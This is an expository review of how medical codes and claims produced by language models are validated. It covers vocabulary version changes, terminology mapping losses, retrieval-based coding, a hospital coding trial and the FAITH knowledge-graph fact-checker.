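In *Methods for Managing Vocabulary Evolution in a Multi-Site Centralized Data Repository*, Roddy, Soto and colleagues (2025) measured how much one vocabulary update affected four collections of hospital records. The records came mostly from neonatal intensive care and held over 85 million entries for more than 26,000 patients. They were in the OMOP format, which translates each hospital's codes into a shared set of standard concepts. The researchers moved from the January 2023 release of the OMOP vocabularies to the February 2025 release and counted the translations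 that no longer led to a valid concept.

| Source of the code | Codes with an invalid target | Entries affected | Patients affected | Codes with a new target found by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published terminologies | 680 | 0.18% | 62% | 94% |
| Added by the project | 182 | 3.2% | 41% | 78% |

A fault in about one entry in 550 can still affect most patients, because each patient had more than 3,000 entries on average. For a checker that reads a patient's whole chart, the share of patients affected matters more than the share of entries.

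The software found new targets by chaining. If code A pointed to concept B, and a later release replaced B with C, the software pointed A to C. This worked much less well for the codes that the project had added for terms missing from the published vocabularies. The software found new targets for 78 per cent of these codes, but those codes accounted for less than a quarter of the affected entries, and staff had to review the rest by hand. The update also moved 343 of the published concepts to a different type of data, such as from observations to drugs. A checker that searches only the medication table could miss an entry that has moved out of it.

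### National versions, translations and local habits

Some records mix several coding systems, as well as several releases, in one field. *Emergency Department Presentations for Low Back Pain by Remoteness and Socioeconomic Status* used data from New South Wales, Australia, where the main diagnosis field held codes from five classifications: SNOMED CT, the Australian version of ICD-10, ICD-9-CM and two others based on ICD-10. To find patients with low back pain, the researchers searched for the ICD-10 code M54.5 and 13 SNOMED CT codes that an American map linked to it. In the United States, M54.5 has been invalid since October 2021, when three more specific codes replaced it. A checker using the current American code list would therefore reject M54.5, even in Australian records.

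Countries also differ in the drugs they use. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026) lists new concepts for products in the national medicines schedule and for medicinal cannabis. An American reference may have no equivalent. At the Korean cancer centre that Jang and colleagues studied, 1.2 per cent of medication terms had no RxNorm code because only some countries had approved the drugs. A checker that treats any drug missing from RxNorm as invalid would reject a correct prescription for one of them, the cancer medicine TS-1.

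Laboratory systems tend to have their own codes, even within the same country, so staff have to match every local code to LOINC. Jang and colleagues found a LOINC code for every laboratory test they tried to match, which shows that suitable codes exist but not how often hospitals make matching errors in everyday work. Good figures for that error rate are hard to find.

A mistake in this matching can be dangerous because it affects every result from the test. If a hospital matches its code for glucose in urine to the LOINC code for glucose in blood, the checker treats each urine result as a blood result. It then raises a false alarm when the model correctly reports glucose in a patient's urine, and accepts the error when the model reports the result as blood glucose.

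Translation makes entity linking harder. Chen, Huang and colleagues, in *MedCT*, used a language model to translate SNOMED CT into Chinese. They had hospital notes annotated with the translated concepts and corrected the terminology where it didn't fit. Their linking software scored 0.51 on English notes and 0.30 on Chinese ones. The score measures the overlap between the text that the software and human annotators linked to each concept, and 1 is a perfect match. The two tests used different notes, so language may not explain the whole gap. However, software based on biomedical models trained mainly on English scored between 0.48 and 0.50 on the English notes and below 0.01 on the Chinese ones. A checker that works well in English may not work at all in another language.

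Abbreviations can mislead a checker even when the reference is complete. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on notes from urologists in Mainz, Germany, in which "ED" means *Erstdiagnose*, or first diagnosis. In English, "ED" often means emergency department or, in urology, erectile dysfunction. Linking software that uses an English list of abbreviations could wrongly assign erectile dysfunction to a man with prostate cancer.

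Some of the German notes were ambiguous even to people. One phrase translates roughly as "history of prostatectomy for prostate cancer 2008", and the year could be that of the operation or the diagnosis. Four people annotated the notes, and a date counted as the first diagnosis only where they all agreed that it clearly was. If a model writes "diagnosed in 2008" for an ambiguous note like this, a checker has no definite diagnosis date to compare it with.

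### What gets lost in translation between terminologies

Charts often use ICD-10-CM for billing, while a checker may rely on SNOMED CT for its is-a relations, in which case it needs a map between the two. Such maps look nearly complete. Hao and colleagues report that one set of OMOP vocabularies maps 97,126 of its 99,130 ICD-10-CM codes (98 per cent) to standard SNOMED CT concepts.

However, a mapped code is not always equivalent to the original. According to the documentation Vanderbilt hosts for these vocabularies, a code without an equivalent is mapped to a more general concept. This is sensible for searches, since the broader concept will still find the patient, but much less useful for checking whether a diagnosis is exactly right.

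The share of codes with a map can also be far lower. *Lost in transformation* looked at 585 kidney-related codes from ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM and found that only 35 per cent mapped to SNOMED CT. It found that 95 per cent mapped to Phecodes, a set of disease groups for research, but one Phecode combined as many as 51 codes. The 35 per cent is so far below the other study's 98 per cent that the two studies, which covered different codes, probably also counted different things as a map. A vendor's claim of "98 per cent mapped" is therefore hard to interpret unless the vendor explains what it counted as a map.

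Coding differences affect rare diseases most. In many American hospitals, clinicians choose a diagnosis from IMO's list of nearly a million phrases, and the system attaches an ICD-10-CM code. Philofsky, Mullen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing EHR Semantic Meaning for Rare Diseases Utilizing a Direct Mapping Strategy*, converted 2,100 rare and 200 common diagnoses from a hospital database to SNOMED CT, both through the ICD-10-CM code and directly from the phrase. The two routes gave the same result for 68 per cent of the common diagnoses but only 43 per cent of the rare ones. Where they differed on a rare disease, reviewers who didn't know which route was which preferred the direct one in 92 per cent of cases. Burrows and colleagues found only 24 to 27 per cent agreement in a different set of diagnoses, and reported lost details such as which side of the body was affected.

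| Clinician's diagnosis | SNOMED CT concept through ICD-10-CM | SNOMED CT concept directly from the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Li-Fraumeni syndrome | Genetic predisposition | Li-Fraumeni syndrome |
| Mesocardia | Congenital heart disease | Mesocardia |
| Shone syndrome | Congenital heart disease | Shone complex |
| Fructose intolerance | Fructose metabolism disorder | Intolerance to food |

Li-Fraumeni syndrome is an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of cancer. If the chart's code has become "genetic predisposition" and the model correctly names the syndrome, the checker can't confirm it and raises a false alarm. The checker could also miss an error if the model confused mesocardia, in which the heart lies in the middle of the chest, with Shone syndrome, a group of obstructions on the left side of the heart. Both heart conditions have the ICD-10-CM code Q24.8, so they become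 identical when mapped through it.

The direct route can also fail. It turns fructose intolerance, an inherited disorder, into an ordinary problem with food. For some terms, including glucose intolerance and molar pregnancy, Philofsky and colleagues found neither result acceptable. Sometimes the target terminology has nothing suitable. *Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* gives the example of an ICD-10 code for assessing a patient with chronic liver disease before a transplant, which maps only to "patient encounter status" and so loses both the liver disease and the transplant.

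A map can also split one code into several concepts. For example, a code for diabetes with a kidney complication may become separate entries for diabetes and kidney disease, with no record that the diabetes caused the kidney disease. *ICD10–SNOMED mapping pitfalls* (Gold, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how such maps can mislead researchers who select patients by code. A checker has a similar problem with a sentence such as "kidney disease due to diabetes", because it can find both conditions in the chart but not the link between them. NLM's *ICD-9-CM to SNOMED CT Map* calls one-to-one maps the most useful because only these allow automatic translation without loss of meaning.

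### What version pinning can fix

Version pinning means recording which release a code comes from and checking the code against that release. SNOMED CT has a standard format for recording the release. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 December 2025 release note* (2025) gives a text string that combines the identifier of the Australian edition with the release date, for use in clinical documents, maps and terminology servers. In Health Samurai's *Chronic Pain SCT*, a list of codes for chronic pain, the entries use this format to specify the March 2024 version of the US edition. Two hospitals that use the list will get the same answer even if one has installed a later edition.

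A terminology server is a program that stores code systems, often in several versions, and answers queries from other software. Many servers use FHIR, a standard published by the organisation HL7 for exchanging health data. FHIR includes a code-validation call, in which the checker sends a code, the name of its code system and, if needed, the version and the expected name. The server returns true or false, usually with a message. The checker can use this call to test whether a code was in ICD-10-CM on the date of a visit, or whether 22298006 is the SNOMED CT code for myocardial infarction. With a server, developers also don't have to copy the terminology into every product and update each copy separately.

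A retired SNOMED CT concept stays in the release files with the label "inactive", so a validation call that tests only whether a code exists can accept a retired code when the checker needs an active one. A code can also fail validation for reasons other than a wrong diagnosis. In HL7's *ComorbidConditionVS ValueSet*, part of a 2019 draft for cancer records that HL7 has since replaced, a correct ICD-10-CM code fails validation under the US rules if an equivalent SNOMED CT code is available.

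Pinning the terminology version can confirm that the child's old code for reflex sympathetic dystrophy was valid in 2016. Linking that code to the current concept takes a map or a person who knows the history, and pinning also can't show whether a valid code fits the patient. No one can pin the model itself to one release, because its training text mixes many releases, mostly without labels. A developer can give the model a particular code list to use as it writes, but the older codes it learned will still influence its output.

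A checker pinned to one release also keeps that release's mistakes. If it used the 2019 edition of SNOMED CT, it would still lack the relations that editors have added since. But a hospital can't move everything to the newest edition at once, because the maps between terminologies come out later. SNOMED International's map to MedDRA, a terminology for side effects, came out in April 2026 and works with the January edition. The Orphanet map for rare diseases came out in September and works with the July edition. A hospital that wants to use both maps as published needs both editions on its server, and neither is the latest.

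Somebody still has to decide when to upgrade and check what has changed. SNOMED International's monthly *International Edition Concept Inactivation Reports* list retired concepts, which can help staff identify the local rules to check. *February 2026 Vocabulary Release Available in Athena* (2026), from Emory University's OMOP data team, advises colleagues to review changed drug concepts before loading a new release, even into a test system. For the October 2026 update to ICD-10-CM, CMS required its Medicare contractors to review all their local automatic checks that contain ICD-10 codes, then update and test them as needed, with an implementation date of 5 October, four days after the new codes took effect.

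## How reliable is checking the codes a model produces?

A checker that uses the right release of the terminology can remove almost every invented code. Real codes assigned to the wrong condition are much harder to catch, and some methods that stop a model from inventing codes can leave more of these errors in the output.

### Invented codes

In 2024, Soroush and colleagues tested how well general language models knew medical codes. Accuracy was below 50 per cent, and the models produced codes that didn't exist, according to *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and Lindsey found models could not distinguish fake codes from valid ones. A language model writes a code a few characters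 at a time, as it writes any other text, so the result isn't guaranteed to be a real code.

Models from 2025 and 2026 still invent codes when they work from memory. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave hospital discharge summaries to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for SNOMED CT codes. Between 11 and 19 per cent of the codes were not in the March 2025 US edition. Counting each distinct code only once raises the share to between 19 and 55 per cent, because most invented codes appeared only a few times.

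Software can catch most invented SNOMED CT codes with simple arithmetic, without looking them up in the terminology. The last digit of each identifier is a check digit calculated from the other digits. In most of the tests, more than 99 per cent of the invented codes had the wrong check digit.

Other bad codes are harder to detect. About 4 per cent of the distinct codes were retired, and a check that only confirms a code exists can accept these. The models also produced real codes from other organisations' additions to SNOMED CT, including those of Britain's National Health Service and the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente.

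When asked for SNOMED CT codes, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave LOINC codes instead. For "MCV", a blood test that measures the size of red blood cells, it once gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that test. It also gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. A checker that accepts any code from any recognised terminology would pass both.

Gaps in SNOMED CT don't explain most of the invented codes. In tests where the researchers marked the phrases for the models to code, the 100 phrases with the most invented codes all had a valid SNOMED CT code. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were short abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV and RDW.

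### Retrieve, restrict, validate, repair

The usual remedy is to let the model look codes up. *Schema-Grounded LLM Extraction for FHIR Patient Digital Twins* (Brens, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes SG-LLM, which does this while turning clinical notes into FHIR records in five steps.

1. **Find the phrases.** A small program marks phrases that may need a code, such as "type 2 diabetes mellitus with neuropathy" (nerve damage). It can mark too many, because the language model can ignore the extras.
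2. **Retrieve candidates.** The system searches an index of SNOMED CT, RxNorm and LOINC for the names closest in meaning to each phrase. It takes the ten best matches from each terminology.
3. **Restrict the model.** The language model receives the note, the candidates and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields a FHIR record must have and what each may contain. The schema controls the structure of the record. Only the written instructions control the choice of code: the model must not invent codes outside the list, and if no candidate is right, it should leave the code out and keep the phrase as text.
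4. **Validate.** HL7's official FHIR validator checks the draft. It would report an error if, for example, the model had written "snomed" where FHIR requires the full web address that identifies SNOMED CT.
5. **Repair.** The system sends the list of errors back to the model and asks for a corrected record. It does this up to three times.

For the diabetes phrase, Brens and colleagues describe a language model without these aids choosing 73211009, the code for diabetes mellitus in general. SG-LLM chose 44054006, the code for type 2 diabetes, which is better but still leaves out the nerve damage. The validator would accept either code, since both are real and fit the field.

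Validity and accuracy therefore need separate figures. The paper gives SG-LLM a validity rate of 0.96, the share of records that pass the validator, and a code accuracy of 0.86, the share of codes that match the authors' own choices in 20 notes. Captions in the paper describe figures in its results tables as placeholders until the experiments have run, so neither figure is evidence that the system works. The design does show why the two would differ, since the repair step passes on only the errors that the validator finds, and the validator doesn't flag a real code for the wrong disease.

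In *Infherno*, Frei, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) tested a similar system. Their software lets a language model search SNOMED CT through a terminology server and returns error messages when the model builds a FHIR record incorrectly. They ran it on ten real discharge documents and counted how many drugs each model recorded, how many of those had a code, and how many had the correct code.

| Model | Drugs recorded | With a code | With the right code |
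|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 104 | 104 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 84 | 84 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 78 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 69 | 63 | 42 |

All four models had the same tools and faced the same structural checks, yet a third of GPT-5's codes were wrong. This shows that a system can produce well-formed records and still get many codes wrong. The test was too small to be much help in deciding which model is best.

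The table also leaves out the drugs that the models missed. Gemini found 61 per cent of the drugs on the researchers' list, and GPT-5 found 41 per cent. Some of these omissions were debatable, since the notes mentioned drugs outside the list of discharge medicines and it was unclear whether they still applied. When Frei and colleagues ignored the drugs that every model had skipped, the figures rose to 94 and 63 per cent. A checker that looks only at codes can't detect these omissions, because the model produces no code for a drug it misses.

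Born and colleagues also tested retrieval with a simpler system. The model picked out phrases, a search returned the five SNOMED CT concepts with the most similar names, and the model chose one of them, or a string of zeros if none was suitable. The table compares this system with the same models recalling codes from memory.

| Measure (range across the three models) | Codes from memory | Codes from five search results |
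|---|---|---|
| Invented codes, as a share of all codes | 11–18% | 0–0.003% |
| Invented codes, as a share of distinct codes | 25–35% | 0–0.02% |
| Retired codes, as a share of distinct codes | 4.3–4.7% | about 0.6% |
| Precision | 68–72% | 16–20% |
| Overlap score with partial credit for similar concepts | 17–27% | 41–45% |

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but precision, here the share of the models' answers that matched the reference labels, fell sharply. The last row shows the opposite trend, which suggests that many of the wrong codes were closely related to the right ones. The search returned only five candidates and the researchers did not try to optimise it, so a better search engine would probably improve the results.

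The accuracy figures are also biased. Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells coding software, and they acknowledge that using this software to produce many of the reference labels favours their own product. The counts of invented codes don't have this bias, because anyone can look up whether a code is in a release.

Results also depend on who judges the output. In *A Hybrid Language Framework for Ontology-Based Clinical Concept Extraction*, Eslami, Dligach and colleagues (2026) had clinicians mark the output of another retrieval system on ten discharge summaries. Its best model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.77 out of 1.

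### When no code fits

A search engine returns its nearest matches even when none of them is right. The model then has to detect that the list contains no good answer, and models are bad at this.

The benchmark by Anjos de Almeida and colleagues uses the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), a list of about 1,300 categories for the symptoms, diagnoses and procedures that general practitioners deal with. The researchers took 437 phrases in Brazilian Portuguese that people had typed into a search engine for these codes. For each phrase, they retrieved the closest entries from a thesaurus of 73,563 terms and gave a language model between 10 and 200 of them. The model had to pick one code, or return an empty answer if nothing matched well enough.

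With the search results, 28 of the 33 models had F1 scores above 0.8, and the best, GPT-4.5 preview, reached 0.874. All but the smallest models almost stopped inventing codes. Without the search results, GPT-4o scored 0.427.

The search engine accounts for most of this score. Taking its first result every time scored 0.804, and the best language model added only 0.07. For a similar task, the system in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (2026) uses a smaller trained model to propose ten broad ICD-10 codes. It calls a language model only when that is likely to help, which was in 32 per cent of cases. The system's first choice was right 83 per cent of the time, though for broad parent codes rather than the full codes used for billing.

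In the primary-care benchmark, 16 per cent of the phrases had no suitable code among the top ten results, and 13 per cent had none among the top 200. The models seldom returned an empty answer, and some picked a code even for an unintelligible phrase. Anjos de Almeida and colleagues found that in 49 per cent of the wrong answers, the list contained a suitable code but the model chose another. In 35 per cent, the phrase was too vague for any code to be suitable. In the remaining 16 per cent, a suitable code existed but the search had missed it. The model should therefore have left the code blank in about half of the wrong answers.

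The scores probably overstate how often a code would be right for a real patient. The phrases came without clinical notes, and any code the annotators considered relevant counted as correct. ICPC-2, for example, has separate codes for chest pain from the heart, the muscles and the lungs, and another for chest pain of unspecified origin. All four are relevant to the phrase "chest pain", but only one belongs in a given patient's record.

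Sometimes the gap is in the thesaurus. The researchers found no entry for one of the phrases, *uso irregular de medicamento* (irregular use of a prescribed medicine). The human coders had settled on A23, a code that covers several risk factors, but a model could not have inferred that code from the search results.

Suppose a doctor writes this phrase about a man who keeps forgetting his blood pressure tablets. The search returns the nearest entries, which could well include P18, the ICPC-2 code for medication abuse. If the model has to choose from the list, it may choose P18.

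| What the system writes | Result of an existence check | What the next doctor sees |
|---|---|---|
| An invented code | Rejected | A warning that the code needs fixing |
| P18, medication abuse | Accepted | A patient who misuses drugs |
| The phrase as text, with no code | Nothing to check | A patient who takes his tablets irregularly |

The existence check gives the correct result in all three rows, but it doesn't help in the worst one. An invented code attracts attention, but P18 is real, current and plausible, so the forced choice has turned a visible gap in the terminology into an error that nobody is likely to notice. A hospital that tracked only invented codes would record this as an improvement.

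Requiring a model to choose a code also leads to invented codes when there is no candidate list. When Born and colleagues marked the phrases and required exactly one code for each, the models invented 34 to 53 per cent of the distinct codes they produced, compared with 25 to 35 per cent when they picked out the phrases themselves. A model that picks its own phrases can skip the ones it has no code for.

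Telling a model in the prompt that it may decline to assign a code is not enough. The benchmark's prompt allowed an empty answer, but the models rarely gave one. *UMCR* (Lamarche and Zouag, 2026) builds the option into the software. For each phrase, a language model uses tools to explore the terminology, then either commits to a concept or "unlinks" the phrase, leaving it without a code. In a later step, a language model reviews each pairing and can reject it. The system averaged an F1 of 0.51 across 11 collections of text, compared with 0.40 and 0.29 for two other methods based on language models. It scored only 0.35 on discharge notes from intensive care, so even with a way to decline, it made many mistakes on the kind of text that hospitals most want to code.

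### Real codes that the note doesn't support

Coding errors also happen when the terminology has the right code. *Hybrid-Code v2* (Yu, 2025) distinguishes codes that don't exist from real codes that are wrong for the patient. Yu's system accepts only codes in its own knowledge base, so by design it can't output an invented one. Its precision was still 88 or 92 per cent (the paper gives both figures), so around one in ten of the codes it assigned was wrong.

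The knowledge base held 1,500 of the roughly 78,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, so besides missing some errors, the system would block any correct code that wasn't among the 1,500. It also checks for evidence in the note, negation ("no sign of pneumonia"), timing and codes that exclude each other. Yu describes these checks as heuristics that reduce errors but don't guarantee a correct code.

Another approach is fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of one task. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) argues that tests using prompts alone substantially underestimate what language models can do after such training. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned four models on all 74,260 pairs of ICD-10-CM codes and descriptions. The share of descriptions that GPT-4o mini matched to exactly the right code rose from 3 to 97 per cent.

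The researchers trained and tested the models on the same list, so the result mostly shows that the models had memorised it. When they changed the word order of the descriptions, the four models matched between 36 and 78 per cent of them. On real clinical notes, the three models they could test got almost nothing right.

Hou and colleagues then trained two of the models further on typing errors, abbreviations and combined diagnoses. They also trained the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 10,000 real discharge summaries and tested it on 2,211 other admissions, mainly for heart and circulatory disease. The first code it gave was exactly right in 69.2 per cent of cases, and at least the category, meaning the first three characters, was right in 87.2 per cent. A code with the right category but the wrong final characters is usually a real code, so checking only that the code exists would usually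 miss the error.

Fine-tuning reduced the number of invented codes. In some of the tests, though, the models made more errors in how specific a code was, because they gave precise codes where they had previously given broad ones. Checking only whether a code exists would detect the drop in invented codes but not the rise in specificity errors.

The errors on real notes were mostly of this invisible sort. The researchers examined 535 wrong codes from 200 of the notes.

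- In 42 per cent of cases, nothing in the note supported the code. One note received a code for tobacco dependence without mentioning smoking.
- In 38 per cent, the note described some symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for the diagnosis.
- In 12 per cent, the model broke a coding rule, for example by giving separate codes for high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease where ICD-10-CM requires a combined code.
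- In 8 per cent, the model misread the context. It coded a woman with a history of cervical cancer and no sign of recurrence as having cervical cancer now.

A rule base could catch the use of separate codes for high blood pressure and kidney disease, because ICD-10-CM's guidelines specify a combination code. The checker can find the other errors only by comparing the codes with the note, which requires judging what the note claims as well as looking up codes.

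### A trial in a working hospital

Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, tested coding models during everyday work at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. They trained the models on about 100,000 of the hospital's discharge summaries from 2019 to 2021. Between October and December 2024, they ran a 13-week randomised pilot trial with ten certified coders. Each week, they assigned each coder either to code by hand or to use suggestions from one of three models. The coders knew when they had AI help but not which model it came from.

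The coders completed 10,688 summaries and worked significantly faster with all three models than by hand. But the time saved is a poor guide to the quality of the suggestions. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, yet its F1 was only 0.53 on the summaries from the trial. Even HAN, an older type of neural network with an F1 of 0.22, saved time. The paper states that the coders' accuracy held up, but the trial's two research questions concerned speed and satisfaction, so the trial is weak evidence on whether the final codes were right.

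The most accurate model was a version of BioMistral, a language model trained on biomedical text. It had an F1 of 0.78 on the trial summaries, and about one in five of its codes disagreed with the coders' choices. These results may overstate its accuracy, because the coders had seen a model's suggestions for many of the summaries, and some of these probably influenced their decisions. At a second hospital, in Taitung, the same model scored 0.64 without retraining. Doctors there tended to spread the relevant details across the document, whereas those in Kaohsiung put most of the codable diagnoses in one section.

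The best model sometimes chose the wrong part of the body within a family of related codes, which is another error that an existence check can't catch. It also failed whenever the right code was absent from its training data. For example, it never produced Z86.16, for a personal history of COVID-19, although the code was in ICD-10-CM and the coders used it. An existence check can't catch this error either, whether the model leaves the code out or gives a different real code instead.

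The trial ended early because Taiwan moved to a new version of ICD-10-CM. The models would probably have needed retraining to produce any codes the new version added.

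## How well can a knowledge graph judge a model's medical claims?

To catch a real code that the note doesn't support, a checker has to judge what a sentence claims. A knowledge graph seems suited to this because it stores relations as well as names. Published graph checkers agree fairly well with clinicians about which answers are better overall, but they are much less reliable on individual claims, especially those that depend on a dose, a type of patient or a time limit.

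### How FAITH scores a claim

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AI conference AAAI 2026) describes FAITH, a checker that scores a model's medical answer without comparing it to a known correct answer.

GPT-4o first splits the answer into claims, using a prompt that includes five examples written by clinicians. It goes over the text several times to find claims it missed, then checks its list for claims it may have made up.

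FAITH then links each subject and object to an identifier in the UMLS. This lets it match "haemoptysis" (coughing up blood) in an answer to "Hemoptysis" in the graph. If it can't match the subject or the object, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. The graph is the first 2025 release of the UMLS, which has more than 23 million relations among 3.4 million concepts.

For each remaining claim, FAITH finds the shortest path between the two entities. Searching every possible path would take too long, and the most direct connection is usually the most relevant. A short path isn't enough, though, since a drug can have a direct link to a disease because it treats it or because it is dangerous in it. FAITH therefore compares the relations on the path with the relation in the claim:

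$$S = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\cos(r_i,\hat{r})$$

Here $k$ is the number of entities on the path, so $k-1$ is the number of relations. The $i$-th relation on the path is $r_i$, and $\hat{r}$ is the relation in the claim. FAITH turns the name of each relation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the meanings are close. $S$ is the average similarity between the claim's relation and each relation on the path.

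The score for the claim divides $S$ by a penalty for long or uninformative paths:

$$W = \frac{S}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{u_{k-1}} + \sum_{j=1}^{k-2}\frac{\exp(\alpha c_j)}{u_j}$$

- $D$ is the penalty. Each entity in the middle of the path adds a term to it, so longer paths score lower.
- $c_j$ is the PageRank of the $j$-th entity in the middle of the path, a measure of how central it is in the graph. A path through a very general concept is weak evidence, because almost everything connects to it.
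- $\alpha$ sets how much centrality counts. Zhou and colleagues use 100.
- $u_j$ measures how often the $j$-th type of relation on the path occurs in the graph together with the type of relation in the claim. The penalty is smaller when the two often occur together.

Suppose a model correctly writes that haemoptysis is a symptom of bronchiectasis, a disease in which damaged airways widen and collect mucus. Suppose the graph also joins the two by a relation called "manifestation of". No entity lies between them, so the score is the similarity multiplied by $u$. For example, if the similarity is 0.9 and $u$ is 0.8, the score is 0.72.

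If the graph lacked that direct relation, the shortest path might run through a broader concept. Haemoptysis is a respiratory symptom, and respiratory symptoms are a manifestation of bronchiectasis. An is-a relation has little in common with "is a symptom of", so it might have a similarity of 0.3 and a $u$ of 0.4. The average similarity falls to 0.6. If "respiratory symptom" has a PageRank of 0.001, the penalty is about 4.0 and the score is 0.15. The claim is still true, but one missing relation has cut its score by almost 80 per cent. Sneezing is also a respiratory symptom, so the false claim that it is a symptom of bronchiectasis could score 0.15 too.

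The penalty for general concepts rarely matters. PageRank values usually add up to 1, so the average across 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003, and the exponential at that value is almost exactly 1. The penalty changes the score noticeably only for concepts thousands of times more central than average.

The score is meant to run from −1 to 1, with negative values suggesting that the claim contradicts medical knowledge. But the penalty is always positive, so the score can be negative only if the average similarity is negative. Embeddings often place words with opposite meanings close together because they appear in similar contexts. If a model writes that the heart drug propranolol is indicated for asthma, and the graph lists it as contraindicated, "indication" and "contraindication" may well have similar embeddings, which would give a dangerous claim a positive score.

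### How FAITH did in tests

FAITH scores an answer by averaging the scores of its claims. Zhou and colleagues used it to compare five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on four sets of medical questions. The five models' FAITH scores all differed significantly, while their scores on several older measures were about the same. Rewording the answers hardly changed their FAITH scores, but the rewordings kept the medical terms, so this test doesn't cover synonyms or hospital abbreviations.

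The comparison with clinicians used 16 questions from a multiple-choice medical dataset. Twenty UK clinicians, each with at least five years' experience, rated answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and the official key. Each clinician rated five answers, and at least two clinicians rated each answer. The correlation between FAITH's scores and the clinicians' ratings was 0.696, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, it was 0.081.

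A correlation of 0.696 is good for an automatic measure, but it comes from at most 48 answers, three to each of 16 questions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. Some of the correlation may also come from the official answers, which clinicians rated highest. A checker could do fairly well by scoring official answers above the models' answers, without finding the particular mistakes in either.

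Finding the mistakes was harder. When clinicians gave an answer less than full marks for factuality, they identified its most incorrect claim, and Zhou and colleagues checked whether FAITH picked out the same one. Its precision was 0.65 and its recall 0.59 (F1 0.62), so it missed about four in ten of the claims that clinicians had identified. In 83.6 per cent of the answers, the identified claim was among FAITH's five lowest-scoring claims. This ranking helps a reviewer check a long answer but is little use for one with only six or seven claims.

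FAITH also scored true and false claims differently in two published collections, HealthFC (750 claims) and BEAR-FACT (300 claims). Some true claims could still score lower than some false ones, so a hospital using FAITH as a checker would have to pick a cutoff and count the true claims it rejects and the false claims it accepts. On 345 summaries of clinical trials, FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with expert ratings.

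Zhou and colleagues tested cutoffs on whole answers by having GPT-4o withhold the lowest-scoring 5 to 50 per cent of its answers to MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The remaining answers were more accurate, and the gain was larger than when the researchers used GPT-4o's own uncertainty to choose which answers to withhold. This is a sensible use of an imperfect score, because the score only has to rank the worse answers near the bottom.

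FAITH's performance fell when Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted 20 per cent of the graph's nodes, and also when they added 20 per cent of false edges (relations between nodes). They don't list random deletion of edges among the causes of the decline. This makes sense in a graph with more than 13 links per concept on average, because if one path disappears there is usually another, slightly longer one. A false edge does more harm because it can create a new shortest path between many pairs of entities. The relations actually missing from SNOMED CT cluster in certain subjects, so a checker could do well in a test with random deletions and still fail throughout one specialty.

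FAITH's performance also changed when it used two other graphs, PrimeKG and OGBL-biokg, although it still ranked the models in the same order.

Zhou and colleagues also used FAITH to study what GPT-4o gets wrong. Nearly half of the lowest-scoring claims concerned the signs and symptoms of diseases, which they attribute to the difficulty of diagnosis. Another possible explanation is that the graph covers symptoms poorly. SNOMED CT, one of its sources, leaves out symptoms that vary from patient to patient. Other UMLS sources include many of them, but if the coverage is patchy, true claims about symptoms will get low scores. FAITH's scores alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

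### What a high score means

FAITH leaves out claims that it can't link to the UMLS, so a high score applies only to the rest of the answer. For example, if an answer makes five textbook claims about diabetes and three claims about a new drug that isn't in the UMLS, FAITH scores only the five about diabetes. The answer may get an excellent score even if everything it says about the drug is wrong.

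FAITH also excludes every claim about a drug the model invented, because the made-up name has no match in the UMLS. The invented name therefore doesn't lower the FAITH score, whereas an invented SNOMED CT code would fail an existence check. Excluding a claim can even raise the average if the claim would have scored poorly.

Zhou and colleagues call the exclusion conservative because FAITH does not score claims for which it has no evidence. That is reasonable for each claim, but the average doesn't show how many claims FAITH skipped. A score of 0.6 based on all eight claims means something different from a score of 0.6 based on two of them, so developers should report coverage alongside the score.

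Some checkers reduce their dependence on the graph by also comparing claims with text. TripleCheck, by González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), checks each claim against both a biomedical graph and the passages the model retrieved before it answered. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that also uses both a graph and text.

### Why a path can't settle dose, patient or time

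Reducing a sentence to subject, relation and object removes most of the conditions that make medical advice safe or unsafe.

| What the model writes | The claim that the checker tests | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Take methotrexate every day for rheumatoid arthritis | Methotrexate treats rheumatoid arthritis | The correct schedule is once a week, and daily doses can be fatal |
| Give aspirin to a child with flu and a fever | Aspirin treats fever | Children with flu risk Reye's syndrome, a rare but serious illness |
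| Give alteplase for an ischaemic stroke that happened two days ago | Alteplase treats ischaemic stroke | Doctors give this clot-dissolving drug within hours of the stroke |

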